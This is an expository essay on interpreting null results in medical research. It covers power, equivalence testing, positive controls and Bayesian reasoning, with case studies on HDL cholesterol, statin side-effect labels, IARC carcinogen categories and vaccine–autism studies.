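Altman and Bland thought that misreading non-significant results was a far greater problem than exaggerating the importance of significant ones. Their 1995 note described a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but enrolled 100 and concluded that the treatments were equally effective. The confidence interval included differences of up to 20 percentage points. The note also described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack,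 only five of which had significant results. Together, the 24 trials showed that the drugs reduced deaths by 22%.

In 2019, Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane combined earlier surveys of 791 articles from five journals and found that 51% of the articles wrongly treated a non-significant result as showing no effect. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found a similar problem in that field. Of 278 claims about non-significant results in abstracts, 63% were stated as no effect and only 26% were stated, correctly, as no significant difference.

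This mistake can affect policy. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a study of whether wild salmon use extra energy to fight off viruses, which bears on whether one of the viruses threatens them. The study's researchers rejected all three of their hypotheses because the results were not statistically significant.

Two small studies that both find no significant association don't show that the association is absent. Some large replication projects counted a replication as successful when the original study and its repeat were both non-significant. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that researchers can almost always achieve this kind of success by making both studies small enough.

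Many non-significant results are some evidence of an effect. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* examined 113 non-significant outcomes that trials had reported as ratios. For 23 of them, the probability that the treatment was better than the control was over 90%. When the analysis started from a heavily sceptical assumption about the treatments, the probability was still over 90% for 20 outcomes.

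### Power

The power of a study is the probability that it will find a significant association if an effect of a given size exists. With 900 patients per group, the muscle-pain trial has about 90% power to detect a risk ratio of 1.5. A non-significant result would not by itself rule out an effect of that size, even though the trial would probably have detected one.

Greenland criticised this argument in a 2012 article, *Nonsignificance plus high power does not imply support for the null over the alternative*, with an example in which a study had high power and a non-significant result, but the data still favoured the alternative. The trial with 900 patients per group is similar. Its result is not significant, with a p-value of about 0.06, but the observed counts are about 2.7 times as probable if the true ratio is 1.5 as they are if it is 1, using the best-fitting background risk for each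 ratio. The trial is therefore weak evidence for the label.

The argument fails because power describes all the results a study might have produced, whereas a "not significant" result can be anything from no difference to one that narrowly missed the threshold. Power is useful for deciding how many patients to enrol. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more informative because it shows which effects the data exclude.

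### Equivalence testing

An equivalence test checks whether a study has excluded every effect large enough to matter. For a label, it has three steps:

1. Choose the smallest effect that the label implies. This is the margin, and researchers should set it before they see the results.
2. Calculate the confidence interval for the effect.
3. Check whether the whole interval lies inside the margin. If it does, the study excludes the predicted effect. If the interval crosses the margin, the study is inconclusive.

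With a margin of 1.2, the whole interval must lie between 0.83 (1/1.2) and 1.2. The trial with 5,000 patients per group meets this requirement. When a label predicts only harm, as "side effect" does, only the upper limit matters.

The standard version consists of two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate, so it uses a 90% interval instead of a 95% one. If $\widehat{RR}$ is the observed ratio, $SE$ is the standard error of its logarithm and $m$ is the margin, the study passes when

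$$\frac{\ln m - \ln \widehat{RR}}{SE} > 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\ln m + \ln \widehat{RR}}{SE} > 1.645.$$

In the trial with 5,000 per group, the standard error is 0.06 and the observed ratio is 1, so both expressions equal $0.182/0.06$, or about 3.0.

The margin determines how large the study must be. If the drug truly has no effect, a trial needs about 4,600 patients per group to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1.2. If the leaflet's claim is only that the drug causes one extra case per 1,000 patients, the margin is 1.01 and the trial needs about 1.6 million per group. No one will run a trial that large, so in practice a randomised trial can't refute a claim of such a small effect.

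Researchers and critics can disagree about the margin. In a 2004 letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, Altman and Bland criticised a trial of removing children's adenoids to prevent ear infections. The researchers had concluded that the operation was not effective, but their confidence interval included an absolute reduction of 18% in the risk of further infections. They had been looking for a 25% reduction, which the trial had excluded if that figure was also absolute. But parents might well want an operation that spared 18 children in every 100 from more ear infections, so "not effective" was too strong.

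It also helps to decide in advance what a failed test would refute. Komel and Klen (2026), in *Trajectory-Oriented Brain Vulnerability Framework for Cognitive Decline in Type 2 Diabetes*, suggest that a set of biological measurements should improve predictions of cognitive decline by at least 10%. If the improvement is smaller, they would reject the claim that the measurements add predictive value, but not the biological theory behind them. This is sensible, although a theory whose predictions keep failing should eventually lose support.

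### Positive controls

A narrow interval doesn't show that a study could have detected the effect. If the pain questionnaire is useless, a larger trial will narrow the interval without getting any better at detecting pain. A positive control checks for this problem by including a known effect that the study ought to find. For example, the organisers could add a third group of patients who take a drug known to cause muscle pain. If the questionnaire shows more pain in that group than in the placebo group, it can detect muscle pain caused by a drug. If it doesn't, the null result is very weak evidence that the new drug doesn't cause muscle pain.

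The control has to resemble the effect in question. A drug that leaves half its users unable to climb stairs would be a poor control for one that causes mild aches, because even a crude questionnaire would detect that severe an effect. The control also tests only the parts of the study that the two comparisons share. It can show that the questionnaire works, but not that patients in the other group took their pills.

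A negative control does the opposite job: it is a comparison where no effect is possible, so an association reveals bias.

### How much a null result should lower confidence

Bayes' theorem shows how far a null result should change someone's confidence in a label. It uses odds, so a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. If $L$ means that the label is true, then

$$\frac{P(L \mid \text{null})}{P(\text{not } L \mid \text{null})} = \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(\text{null} \mid L)}{P(\text{null} \mid \text{not } L)}.$$

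Suppose someone gives the label a 50% chance of being true, and a study has 80% power and a 5% error rate. The study will produce a null result 20% of the time if the label is true and 95% of the time if it is false. A null result therefore multiplies the odds, which start at 1 to 1, by $0.20/0.95$, or 0.21. This lowers the probability that the label is true to $0.21/1.21$, or about 17%. With 20% power, the multiplier is $0.80/0.95$, or 0.84, and the label still has a 46% chance of being true.

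These figures assume that nothing hid the effect. But suppose there is a 30% chance that an auxiliary assumption failed in a way that would completely hide a real effect. If the label is true, there are then two ways to get a null result. There is a 70% chance that the study works, in which case it misses the effect 20% of the time. There is a 30% chance that the effect is hidden, in which case the study produces a null result 95% of the time, just as it would if the label were false. The total is

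$$0.7 \times 0.20 + 0.3 \times 0.95 = 0.425.$$

The multiplier is $0.425/0.95$, or 0.447, which leaves the label with a probability of about 31%.

| Study | Probability of a null if the label is true | Probability of the label after a null |
|---|---|---|
| 20% power, nothing hidden | 0.80 | 46% |
| 80% power, nothing hidden | 0.20 | 17% |
| 80% power, 30% chance of a hidden effect | 0.425 | 31% |
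| 100% power, 30% chance of a hidden effect | 0.285 | 23% |

The last row shows that even with unlimited patients, the label would keep a 23% chance of being true, because the auxiliary assumption would still be in doubt. A positive control could help more than a larger study. If it reduced the chance of a hidden effect from 30% to 10%, a study with 80% power would lower the label's probability to 22%, slightly below the 23% reached with unlimited patients and no control.

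The calculation also shows how much triangulation helps. Two null results from studies with 80% power would lower the label's probability to 25% if both studies depended on the same doubtful assumption, but to 17% if they depended on unrelated, equally doubtful assumptions.

The starting probability matters too. If other evidence had already made the label 95% probable, a null result from a study with 80% power and no hidden effect would lower that probability only to 80%. It would then be reasonable to keep the label and look for a fault in the study.

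This version of the formula uses only the fact that the result was null. Using the observed data is better. In the trial with 900 patients per group, knowing only that the result was "not significant" would lower a 50% probability to about 10%. The actual counts favour a ratio of 1.5 over 1 by 2.7 to 1, so they would raise the same 50% to 73%.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* uses the convention that a factor below one third counts as evidence of absence, and a factor near 1 means that the data can't distinguish between the hypotheses. The factor depends on how large an effect the label predicts. If a sound trial with 5,000 patients per group finds no difference in pain, the data favour no effect over a ratio of 1.5 by more than a billion to one, but they hardly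 distinguish between no effect and a ratio of 1.01.

### HDL, the "good cholesterol"

Doctors call the cholesterol in low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles in the blood "bad". They call the cholesterol in high-density lipoprotein (HDL) particles "good" because people with more of it have fewer heart attacks. But people with low HDL cholesterol also tend to be heavier and are more likely to have diabetes, so the association doesn't show that HDL protects against heart attacks.

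Mendelian randomisation can test whether HDL affects heart disease. For most genes, each parent has two copies and passes on one at random. If a variant of a gene raises HDL, the people who inherit it are like patients randomly assigned in a trial to a lifetime of higher HDL. The comparison is valid only if the variant changes HDL, is not associated with other causes of heart disease (such as ancestry), and affects heart disease only through HDL.

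*Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction* (Voight, Peloso and colleagues, 2012) studied a variant of the gene for endothelial lipase, an enzyme that breaks down HDL. About 2.6% of people carry the variant. Carriers had HDL cholesterol 0.14 mmol/L higher on average, but the researchers found no clear differences in LDL, blood pressure, weight or other risk factors. The researchers predicted from the ordinary association between HDL and heart attacks that carriers would have an odds ratio of 0.87 (interval 0.84 to 0.91), or 13% lower odds of a heart attack. In 20,913 people who had had a heart attack and 95,407 who had not, the observed odds ratio was 0.99 (0.88 to 1.11).

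The researchers also combined 14 common variants into a score. An increase of one standard deviation in HDL usually goes with an odds ratio of 0.62 for heart attack, but the same increase due to the score had an odds ratio of 0.93 (0.68 to 1.26). A similar score for LDL, built as a positive control, was clearly associated with heart attacks, with an odds ratio of 2.13 (1.69 to 2.69).

The result for the single variant was less definitive than Harrison, Holmes and Humphries (2012) described it in an accompanying comment, *Mendelian randomisation, lipids, and cardiovascular disease*. The observed interval excludes the predicted value of 0.87 by only 0.01 and overlaps the upper part of the predicted range. Allowing for the uncertainty in both estimates, the p-value for their difference is about 0.04. Voight and colleagues said they had 90% power to detect the predicted effect, but the width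 of their interval implies only about 65%. By these figures, the data are about 9 times as likely if the variant has no effect as if it has the predicted one. That would lower a 50% probability that HDL has the predicted effect to about 10%, if the variant affects heart disease only through HDL.

The positive control showed that the data on heart attacks were sound and that the method could detect a large effect of common variants, but not that the study would detect a 13% reduction among the few people who carry a rare variant.

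### The result changes

Later studies had more data on the same variant. *Lipid and metabolic syndrome traits in coronary artery disease* (Thomas, Wei and Tall, 2021) cites a study with 60,801 cases of coronary artery disease that found an odds ratio of 0.90 (0.82 to 1.00). Its own analysis, with 122,733 cases, also found 0.90, with a narrower interval of 0.86 to 0.95. (The outcome was slightly broader than in the 2012 study, which counted only heart attacks.) The variant that had seemed to have no effect was now associated with less disease. The new estimate lies inside both the interval that Voight and colleagues observed and the range they predicted.

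The assumption that the variant affected only HDL was wrong. In *Endothelial lipase mediates efficient lipolysis of triglyceride-rich lipoproteins*, Khetarpal, Vitali and colleagues (2021) combined data from several very large groups and found that carriers also had higher LDL cholesterol and higher triglycerides, another kind of blood fat. These differences had been too small for the earlier study to detect. The earlier null result for heart attacks therefore depended partly on null results for LDL and triglycerides that were not precise enough.

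Higher LDL would have offset part of any benefit from higher HDL. Thomas and colleagues report that variants of this gene change LDL 25–35% as much as they change HDL, and that each standard deviation of LDL raises the odds of coronary disease by 55%. The variant raises HDL by about 0.29 standard deviations, so the extra LDL should raise the odds by 3–5%. This moves the predicted ratio from 0.87 to about 0.90, which is what the larger study found. The inputs are rough, so the close match is partly luck.

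The score has a similar weakness. Thomas and colleagues found that only 36% of the variants linked to HDL had no detectable effect on other blood fats, weight, diabetes or blood pressure. When they removed every variant with even a slight sign of such an effect, six were left. They argue that this makes scores built from supposedly HDL-only variants invalid.

Swanson, Labrecque and Hernán (2018), in *Causal null hypotheses of sustained treatment strategies*, make a more general objection to null results from this method. Variants that change the level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, have no association with heart disease. Swanson and colleagues point out that this is consistent with the protein having no effect on heart disease, but also with it having one. That is true of any null result, but a precise one can still count against a label that predicts an effect of a particular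 size.

### From concentration to function

If HDL concentration itself protected people, it should not matter which gene raised it. For the endothelial lipase variant, Thomas and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 0.64 per standard deviation of HDL, almost the same as the ordinary association of 0.62. That result alone might seem to support the original label. But variants of *LCAT* and *LIPC* also raise HDL and are associated with more coronary disease. The odds ratio is 1.28 per standard deviation for each gene, with both intervals entirely above 1.

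These opposite associations are stronger evidence against the simple label than the 2012 null result. They also suggest another way a score might show no association, by averaging variants that accompany a benefit with variants that accompany a harm.

Thomas and colleagues suggest that HDL concentration is a stand-in for how well HDL particles remove cholesterol from cells in the artery wall and carry it back to the liver, which the studies did not measure. A change that improves this process may protect people, but one that only leaves more cholesterol in each particle may not. On this view, a blood test can show high HDL even when the particles remove little cholesterol from the artery wall.

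Drug trials also count against the simple label, although most of the drugs do more than raise HDL. Voight and colleagues cite the AIM-HIGH trial, in which adding niacin to a statin raised HDL but did not reduce heart attacks and other cardiovascular events. Torcetrapib also raised HDL, but researchers stopped its main trial early because patients taking it had more cardiovascular events. Harrison and colleagues note that its effect on blood pressure might have been responsible. In the 2017 REVEAL trial, a related drug, anacetrapib, roughly doubled HDL and reduced major coronary events by 9%, but it also lowered LDL, which could explain the benefit.

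The AEGIS-II trial, reported in 2024, also failed to support the theory about HDL function. It tested infusions of the main protein in HDL, which increase the removal of cholesterol from cells. Among about 18,000 people who had recently had a heart attack, 4.8% of those on the infusions and 5.2% of those on placebo died of cardiovascular causes or had another heart attack or a stroke within 90 days. The hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occurred in the two groups, was 0.93 (0.81 to 1.05). This null result doesn't exclude a 15% reduction, and it provides little evidence about the effects of a lifetime of better-functioning HDL.

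By 2025, drug developers had largely stopped treating a rise in HDL as a benefit in itself. Obicetrapib is in the same drug family as torcetrapib and also raises HDL sharply, but the main outcome of its large BROADWAY trial, published that year, was the change in LDL. HDL is still used as a marker of risk. The American Heart Association's PREVENT calculator, for example, includes it when estimating a person's chance of heart disease.

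Researchers narrowed the label instead of dropping it. Over the usual range of HDL levels, people with more HDL still tend to have fewer heart attacks, but it is false that every way of raising HDL prevents them. It remains plausible but unproven that some of what HDL does protects the arteries. Voight and colleagues had concluded only that some genetic ways of raising HDL do not seem to lower the risk of heart attack. *High HDL-Cholesterol Paradox* later summarised their conclusion as the broader claim that HDL cholesterol was not a cause at all.

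As with electromagnetic hypersensitivity, a defender could make the narrower label impossible to refute by saying that any drug that fails must have raised the wrong kind of HDL. To avoid this, researchers have to measure the function first and state how much an improvement should reduce the risk of heart attacks. Voight and colleagues suggested looking for inherited variants that change HDL's function and checking whether they also change that risk. A precise enough null result from such a study could refute the narrower label.

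## How medical authorities treat null results

Researchers could narrow the idea of "good cholesterol" without anyone's approval, but when an authority issues a label, someone has to decide formally whether null results justify removing it. Medical authorities have faced this decision over the side effects listed in statin leaflets, over chemicals that might cause cancer, and over childhood vaccines and autism, and they have applied very different standards of proof.

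### Side effects in statin leaflets

The European guideline on product information sets a deliberately low bar, asking companies to list an adverse reaction when a causal link is "at least a reasonable possibility". In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a meta-analysis on statin side effects listed in package*, the pharmacoepidemiologist Stephen Evans explains that trials before approval typically have fewer than 1,500 patients, too few to reveal rare harms. After approval, regulators watch for reports about individual patients and tend to add suspected effects as a precaution.

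The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, describes a review of statins in *Statins update to product safety information*. The review started from reported cases and published literature. In separate advice, *Statins*, the regulator told patients that further side effects had been "reported in association with statins". Read literally, this is a claim about what was reported, so no trial could refute it. But most patients who see a symptom in a list of side effects will assume that the drug causes it.

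The cardiologist Anum Saeed traces the fear that statins cause memory loss to a 2012 label change by the FDA, the American regulator (Halpern 2026, *Why Patients Fear Statins Will Affect Their Memory*). The new label mentioned rare reports of forgetfulness and memory loss, which cleared up a median of three weeks after patients stopped the drug.

Recovery after stopping a drug does not prove that the drug caused the symptoms, because people also recover after stopping a placebo. Frances Wood and colleagues (2020) recruited 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects. Over a year, they took a statin in four of the months, a placebo in four and no tablets in four, in random order. Their average symptom score was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Taking a tablet, whatever it contained, therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the increase in symptoms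 on the statin.

In February 2026, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration, an international group that pools data from statin trials, published the largest test of the leaflets, *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels* (Reith, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026). The researchers searched the UK product information for five statins and sorted 555 medical terms into 66 possible side effects. They then counted first reports of each side effect in 19 double-blind trials that compared a statin with a placebo, with 123,940 participants and a median follow-up of 4.5 years.

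With 66 comparisons, a 5% threshold would produce about three false alarms even if statins did nothing. The researchers therefore used a stricter rule, which controls the proportion of false alarms among the results it flags. Four outcomes passed:

| Outcome | Reports on statin | Reports on placebo | Rate ratio (95% interval) | Extra cases per 100,000 people a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal liver transaminases | 783 | 556 | 1.41 (1.26 to 1.57) | 90 |
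| Other abnormal liver tests | 651 | 518 | 1.26 (1.12 to 1.41) | 50 |
| Changes in urine composition | 556 | 472 | 1.18 (1.04 to 1.33) | 30 |
| Oedema (swelling from fluid) | 3,495 | 3,299 | 1.07 (1.02 to 1.12) | 70 |

(Transaminases are liver enzymes. The rate ratio compares how often people report a problem per year and is close to the risk ratio when the problem is uncommon.)

Four further trials, with 30,724 participants, compared higher and lower doses. The higher dose roughly doubled reports of abnormal transaminases (ratio 2.06, interval 1.66 to 2.57) and nearly doubled those of other abnormal liver tests (1.87, 1.56 to 2.24). It produced no significant excess of oedema or urine changes, and Reith and colleagues conclude that this does not support a causal effect on either.

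That conclusion is stronger than the dose trials allow. If oedema and urine changes were as common in those trials as in the placebo-controlled ones, and the higher dose added as much risk as a statin adds over placebo, the dose trials would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting either effect at the 5% significance level. The missing dose-response is therefore weak evidence against causation, and statins may still cause both effects.

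The liver results also depend on which statin people took. Most of the increase with dose came from 80 mg of atorvastatin, the highest available dose. Excluding the placebo-controlled trial of that dose lowers the ratio for other abnormal liver tests to 1.09 (0.96 to 1.23), so a warning about statins in general partly reflects results for one drug at one dose.

### How much the statin nulls exclude

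Reith and colleagues found no significant excess for the other 62 outcomes, including memory problems, depression and disturbed sleep, and concluded that the trials "do not support" a causal relationship. The University of Oxford's press release, *Statins do not cause the majority of side effects listed in package* (2026), restated this as a claim that statins do not cause most of these conditions. That is a fair reading for some of the 62, but for others it confuses missing evidence with evidence of absence.

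The finding on memory is one of the stronger null results. Each year, 0.2% of people in both the statin group and the comparison group reported cognitive or memory impairment, or about 500 reports per group. If the numbers were exactly equal, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates would run from about 0.88 to 1.13. At the upper limit, statins would cause roughly one extra report a year for every 4,000 people taking them.

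Whether this refutes the leaflet depends on how common the side effect is supposed to be. In UK product information, the standard term "uncommon" means between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 users. If statins caused memory problems in 1 in 100 users, the trials should have recorded about 620 extra reports and a ratio of about 2.2, which their results clearly exclude. An effect in 1 in 1,000 users would add about 62 reports and give a ratio of 1.12, which the results do not quite exclude.

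For an outcome that affects 1% of people a year, the trials had about 80% power to detect a ratio of 1.09 at a 1% significance level, before the correction for multiple comparisons. Power was much lower for rare outcomes. Two of the 66 outcomes had fewer than ten reports in total, so their null results provide almost no evidence about causation.

Ian Douglas, a pharmacoepidemiologist who commented for the Science Media Centre, points out that the statin study could miss effects that the product information calls very rare, meaning fewer than one in 10,000 users. Such an effect would add at most about six cases among the 62,028 people on statins. If 500 people in each group had the condition anyway, nobody would notice six more. Douglas calls the study very well conducted and suspects that statins don't cause some of the listed effects, but he is less certain that the evidence is conclusive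 for all of them.

The stricter threshold used to correct for multiple comparisons reduces false alarms in a search for new side effects, but it also makes "no significant excess" easier to obtain, which is a problem when the aim is to delete a warning. An equivalence test with a margin based on each listed frequency would have suited the question better.

Reith and colleagues have good evidence that the trials could detect some side effects. Earlier analyses by the same collaboration found more muscle symptoms and more new diagnoses of diabetes on statins, and these known effects serve as positive controls. The relative increase in first reports of muscle symptoms was only 3%, but over a quarter of the participants reported such symptoms, so this control mainly shows that the trials could detect small changes in a very common complaint. It is less informative about problems that patients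 seldom mention unless a doctor asks, such as sexual difficulties.

All 66 outcomes came from adverse-event reports. Four of the placebo-controlled trials, with 38% of the participants, planned to collect mainly serious events, sometimes with a selection of others, so many memory lapses and bad nights in those trials probably went unrecorded. Because the trials were double-blind, they should have missed about the same share in each group, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio would be misleading if statins caused only mild problems and the trials counted only severe ones. Reith and colleagues point out that two of the trials, PROSPER and the Heart Protection Study, assessed memory in more detail and also found no effect.

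Critics raised two other problems:

- **People who stop the tablets.** The researchers counted everyone in the group to which chance had assigned them, which keeps the comparison fair but can dilute a harm. If a statin raised a risk by 20% while people took it, and they were off the drug for a quarter of the follow-up, the trial would show an increase of 15%.
- **People who never entered the trials.** In Science Media Centre Spain's *Statins cause almost none of the side effects listed in their package* (2026), the cardiologist Héctor Bueno notes that trials often leave out frail patients with several diseases, and give little information about drug interactions. The average age in the placebo-controlled trials was 63, and 72% of the participants were men.

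The Heart Protection Study, the largest of the 19 trials, was selective in another way. Its organisers gave 32,145 people simvastatin for several weeks before randomisation, and only 20,536 went on to the trial. Most of those who dropped out did so for reasons other than side effects, but anyone who reacted badly in those weeks could leave before the comparison began.

The trials also can't exclude harms that take longer to appear than the few years they lasted.

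These limits would justify keeping some warnings if an unnecessary warning cost nothing, but it can be expensive. Reith and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 200,000 UK patients stopped taking statins in the six months after October 2013, following misleading claims about side effects. Depending on how many started again, this could have led to 2,000 to 6,000 avoidable heart attacks, strokes and similar events over ten years. Douglas and Evans both say that a side effect is hard to remove once it is on a label, and Douglas regards this as a failing of the system. (Evans sits on the study's advisory board, so he is not an outside judge of it.)

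The MHRA has used trial results to revise a warning without deleting it. MHRA's *January 2026 Safety Roundup* (2026) announced new wording on muscle symptoms for all statins, in response to the collaboration's earlier analysis of muscle pain. The product information will state that statins cause a 3% relative increase in first reports of mild muscle pain or weakness, mostly in the first year, and that more than 90% of these reports from people taking statins have other causes. Including the size of the effect makes the warning more useful and easier to test. The change came shortly before the February paper, which calls for label revisions covering many more conditions.

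### Carcinogens and the empty category

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the cancer agency of the WHO, judges whether chemicals, jobs, foods and other "agents" can cause cancer. Its rules are in a document called the Preamble. Most of them concern the evidence for a causal label, but the Preamble also sets conditions for concluding that human studies provide "evidence suggesting lack of carcinogenicity":

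- Several good studies cover the full range of exposure that people encounter.
- The studies agree in finding no positive association with the cancers they examined, at any level of exposure.
- Their confidence intervals, separately or combined, are narrow, with an upper limit below or close to a ratio of 1.
- Reviewers can rule out bias and confounding with reasonable confidence.
- The follow-up is long enough for cancers to appear. The 2006 version specified that studies with latent periods much shorter than 30 years could not provide this kind of evidence.

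Even then, the conclusion applies only to the cancers, populations, exposures and length of observation the studies covered. The Preamble adds that nobody can ever exclude a very small risk.

These are the right conditions, since each addresses a way a study could miss a real cause, but they are very hard to satisfy. Suppose 1% of a population has an exposure that does not cause a certain cancer, and researchers want an upper confidence limit of 1.05 on the relative risk. They would need about 1,600 cases among exposed people. If the cancer occurs in 5 of every 100,000 people a year, they would have to follow a million exposed people for 32 years, and the result would cover only one type of cancer.

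Until 2019, IARC had a category called Group 4 for agents that were "probably not carcinogenic to humans". It evaluated more than 1,000 agents and put only one in Group 4: caprolactam, the raw material for a kind of nylon. IARC considered the human evidence inadequate, so it did not base the classification on null results in people. It used an alternative rule for agents that caused no cancer in animals, where other laboratory evidence strongly supported the same conclusion.

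IARC abolished Group 4 when it revised the Preamble in 2019, and caprolactam moved to Group 3, "not classifiable as to its carcinogenicity to humans". Group 3 has about 500 agents, most of which lack good evidence in either direction. If a Group 3 agent has been well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity, a working group can now add a sentence to the evaluation to say so. This separates well-tested chemicals from untested ones, but readers who look only at the group number will miss the difference.

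The demanding conditions are one reason Group 4 stayed nearly empty. Another is that IARC chooses agents partly because somebody already suspects them, so it seldom reviews harmless substances. A third is that the label covers every cancer. In 2016, an IARC working group found evidence suggesting that coffee does not cause cancer of the pancreas, liver, breast, prostate or lining of the womb. Coffee drinking was even associated with a lower risk of liver cancer. But the working group found the evidence on more than 20 other cancers inadequate, so it put coffee in Group 3.

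Kundi describes the result as an inherent imbalance, because a study must be much larger and better to rule out a carcinogen than to support one. He also points out that the reviewers cleared PCBs of causing any cancer, a conclusion that IARC's system does not contain. The caution proved justified in 2013, when another IARC working group put PCBs in Group 1 (established human carcinogens), mainly because of their association with melanoma, a skin cancer.

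The US Environmental Protection Agency has labeled many pesticides "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans." It can use this label if good studies in two animal species find no cancer and nothing else raises concern, and it can limit the label to exposures below a certain dose. The agency's category contains more chemicals than IARC's equivalent because the agency accepts animal studies in place of decades of human data and is willing to make a narrower claim. This is more useful to someone who has to approve a pesticide, but a chemical in the agency's category may not have met anything like IARC's conditions for human studies.

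### Vaccines and autism

In 1998, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, and reported that the parents of eight had linked the onset of symptoms to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. By then, researchers had tested the claim in much larger groups. Suspicion had also spread to other vaccine ingredients, including thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury, and aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response.

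Denmark suits these studies because its national registers record both vaccinations and diagnoses. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues published a study of MMR there in 2002. Anders Hviid and colleagues published one on thimerosal in 2003 and a larger MMR study in 2019. Niklas Andersson, Hviid and others examined aluminium in 2025.

| Study | Children | Comparison | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
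| Madsen and colleagues, 2002 | 537,303 | Autistic disorder, with and without MMR | 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |
| Hviid and colleagues, 2003 | 467,450 | Autism, whooping cough vaccine with and without thimerosal | 0.85 (0.60 to 1.20) |
| Hviid and colleagues, 2019 | 657,461 | Autism, with and without MMR | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.02) |
| Andersson and colleagues, 2025 | 1,224,176 | Neurodevelopmental disorders, including autism, per extra milligram of aluminium | 0.93 (0.90 to 0.97) |

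The 2019 study included 6,517 children with autism. If the true ratio were 1.02, the upper limit, MMR would account for about 2% of the cases among vaccinated children, or roughly 120 cases over 12 years of births. The ratio would have to be 2 for vaccination to account for half the cases among vaccinated children.

Confounding could hide a somewhat larger effect. Parents who notice early signs of autism, or who already have an autistic child, may avoid vaccination. This would leave more autistic children in the unvaccinated group and make the vaccine look protective. If this bias alone explains why the 2019 estimate was 0.93 rather than 1, correcting for it would raise the upper limit from 1.02 to about 1.10. Even then, MMR would account for at most 9% of cases among vaccinated children.

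Defenders of a link between vaccines and autism often reply that vaccines harm only a vulnerable minority. In 2019, Hviid and colleagues looked for an increased risk among children with autistic siblings or other risk factors, and for clusters of diagnoses in particular periods after vaccination. They found neither. Anjali Jain and colleagues (2015) studied 95,727 American children who had older siblings. Among those whose older sibling had autism, the relative risk of autism after two doses of MMR was 0.56 at age five (0.31 to 1.01). Confounding is probably strongest in these families, so this result is weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

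No such study can show that vaccination has never caused autism in anyone. About 1% of the children in the 2019 study had a diagnosis, so if MMR caused autism in one child in 10,000, the ratio would be about 1.01, which is inside the interval. A vulnerable group of that size is possible, but the studies provide no evidence that it exists, and a group that small could not explain why autism diagnoses have become so common.

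### The CDC's change of wording

On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism. It had previously told parents there that vaccines do not cause autism. The CDC now wrote that this was not an evidence-based claim, because "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism", and that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. It kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a note attributing the heading's retention to an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change. He accepted that large studies of MMR and thimerosal had found no link, but said there were gaps in the research on other vaccines.

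A null result for MMR does not automatically apply to every other vaccine. In 2012, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an American scientific academy, examined 158 pairings of a vaccine and a possible harm. It concluded that the evidence "favors rejection" of a causal link between MMR and autism, the most negative verdict its rules allowed and one it reached for only five pairings. It found the evidence inadequate to decide either way for 135 pairings, including autism and the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

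The later Danish study of aluminium filled part of that gap by covering the vaccines that contain it, including the combined one. But only about 1% of the children had received no aluminium by age two, so the researchers mainly compared larger doses with smaller ones. Danish children also receive fewer vaccines than American children, so the study didn't test part of the American range of exposure. Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the study, and it refused. He cited a supplementary result in which each extra milligram of aluminium was associated with a 67% higher rate of Asperger's syndrome among children born from 2007 to 2018. But the researchers tested 50 disorders and divided the children in several ways, so some alarming results will appear by chance, and this one conflicts with the overall result for neurodevelopmental disorders.

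American manufacturers had removed thimerosal from almost all routine vaccines for young children by 2001, but autism diagnoses kept rising. This counts against thimerosal as a major cause, by Kundi's rule that confidence should fall when exposure changes and the disease rate does not change accordingly. It can't exclude a small effect, because wider awareness and broader definitions of autism were increasing diagnoses at the same time.

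The WHO replied on 11 December 2025. Its vaccine safety committee had reviewed 31 studies from 2010 to 2025 on vaccines, including those with thimerosal. Twenty found no evidence of an association with autism. The other 11 suggested one, but the committee judged that they had serious flaws and a high risk of bias. It also reviewed research on aluminium and reaffirmed its earlier conclusion that vaccines do not cause autism. The American Academy of Pediatrics answered the CDC by citing more than 40 high-quality studies from seven countries, covering over 5.6 million people.

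Counts like these are less persuasive than they sound, because a small study can easily find "no evidence". The 2019 interval, with its upper limit of 1.02, is the better reply. The CDC's new wording was still in place when the WHO replied.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. "Studies have not ruled out the possibility" is true if it means that no one has proved that vaccines have never caused autism in any child. The same is true of paracetamol, bananas and tap water, so it gives parents no reason to suspect vaccines in particular. If the sentence means that vaccines might cause a large share of autism, the evidence on MMR contradicts it. "Vaccines do not cause autism" is a reasonable summary for a parent. More exactly, MMR causes at most a small fraction of cases, if any, and good studies of several other vaccine exposures have also found no increase in autism.

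### Who has to prove what

The authorities differ most in what they assume before the null results arrive:

| Authority | Starting position | What null results must do |
|---|---|---|
| Drug regulators | Keep a listed side effect while a causal link is a reasonable possibility | Make the link no longer a reasonable possibility |
| IARC | Leave an agent unclassified if the evidence is weak in both directions | Exclude all but very small risks, across exposures and over decades |
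| WHO vaccine committee | Look for reliable evidence of harm | Be consistent across good studies, with no credible evidence against them |
| CDC page, November 2025 | Treat a link as open until studies rule it out | Exclude any possibility of harm |

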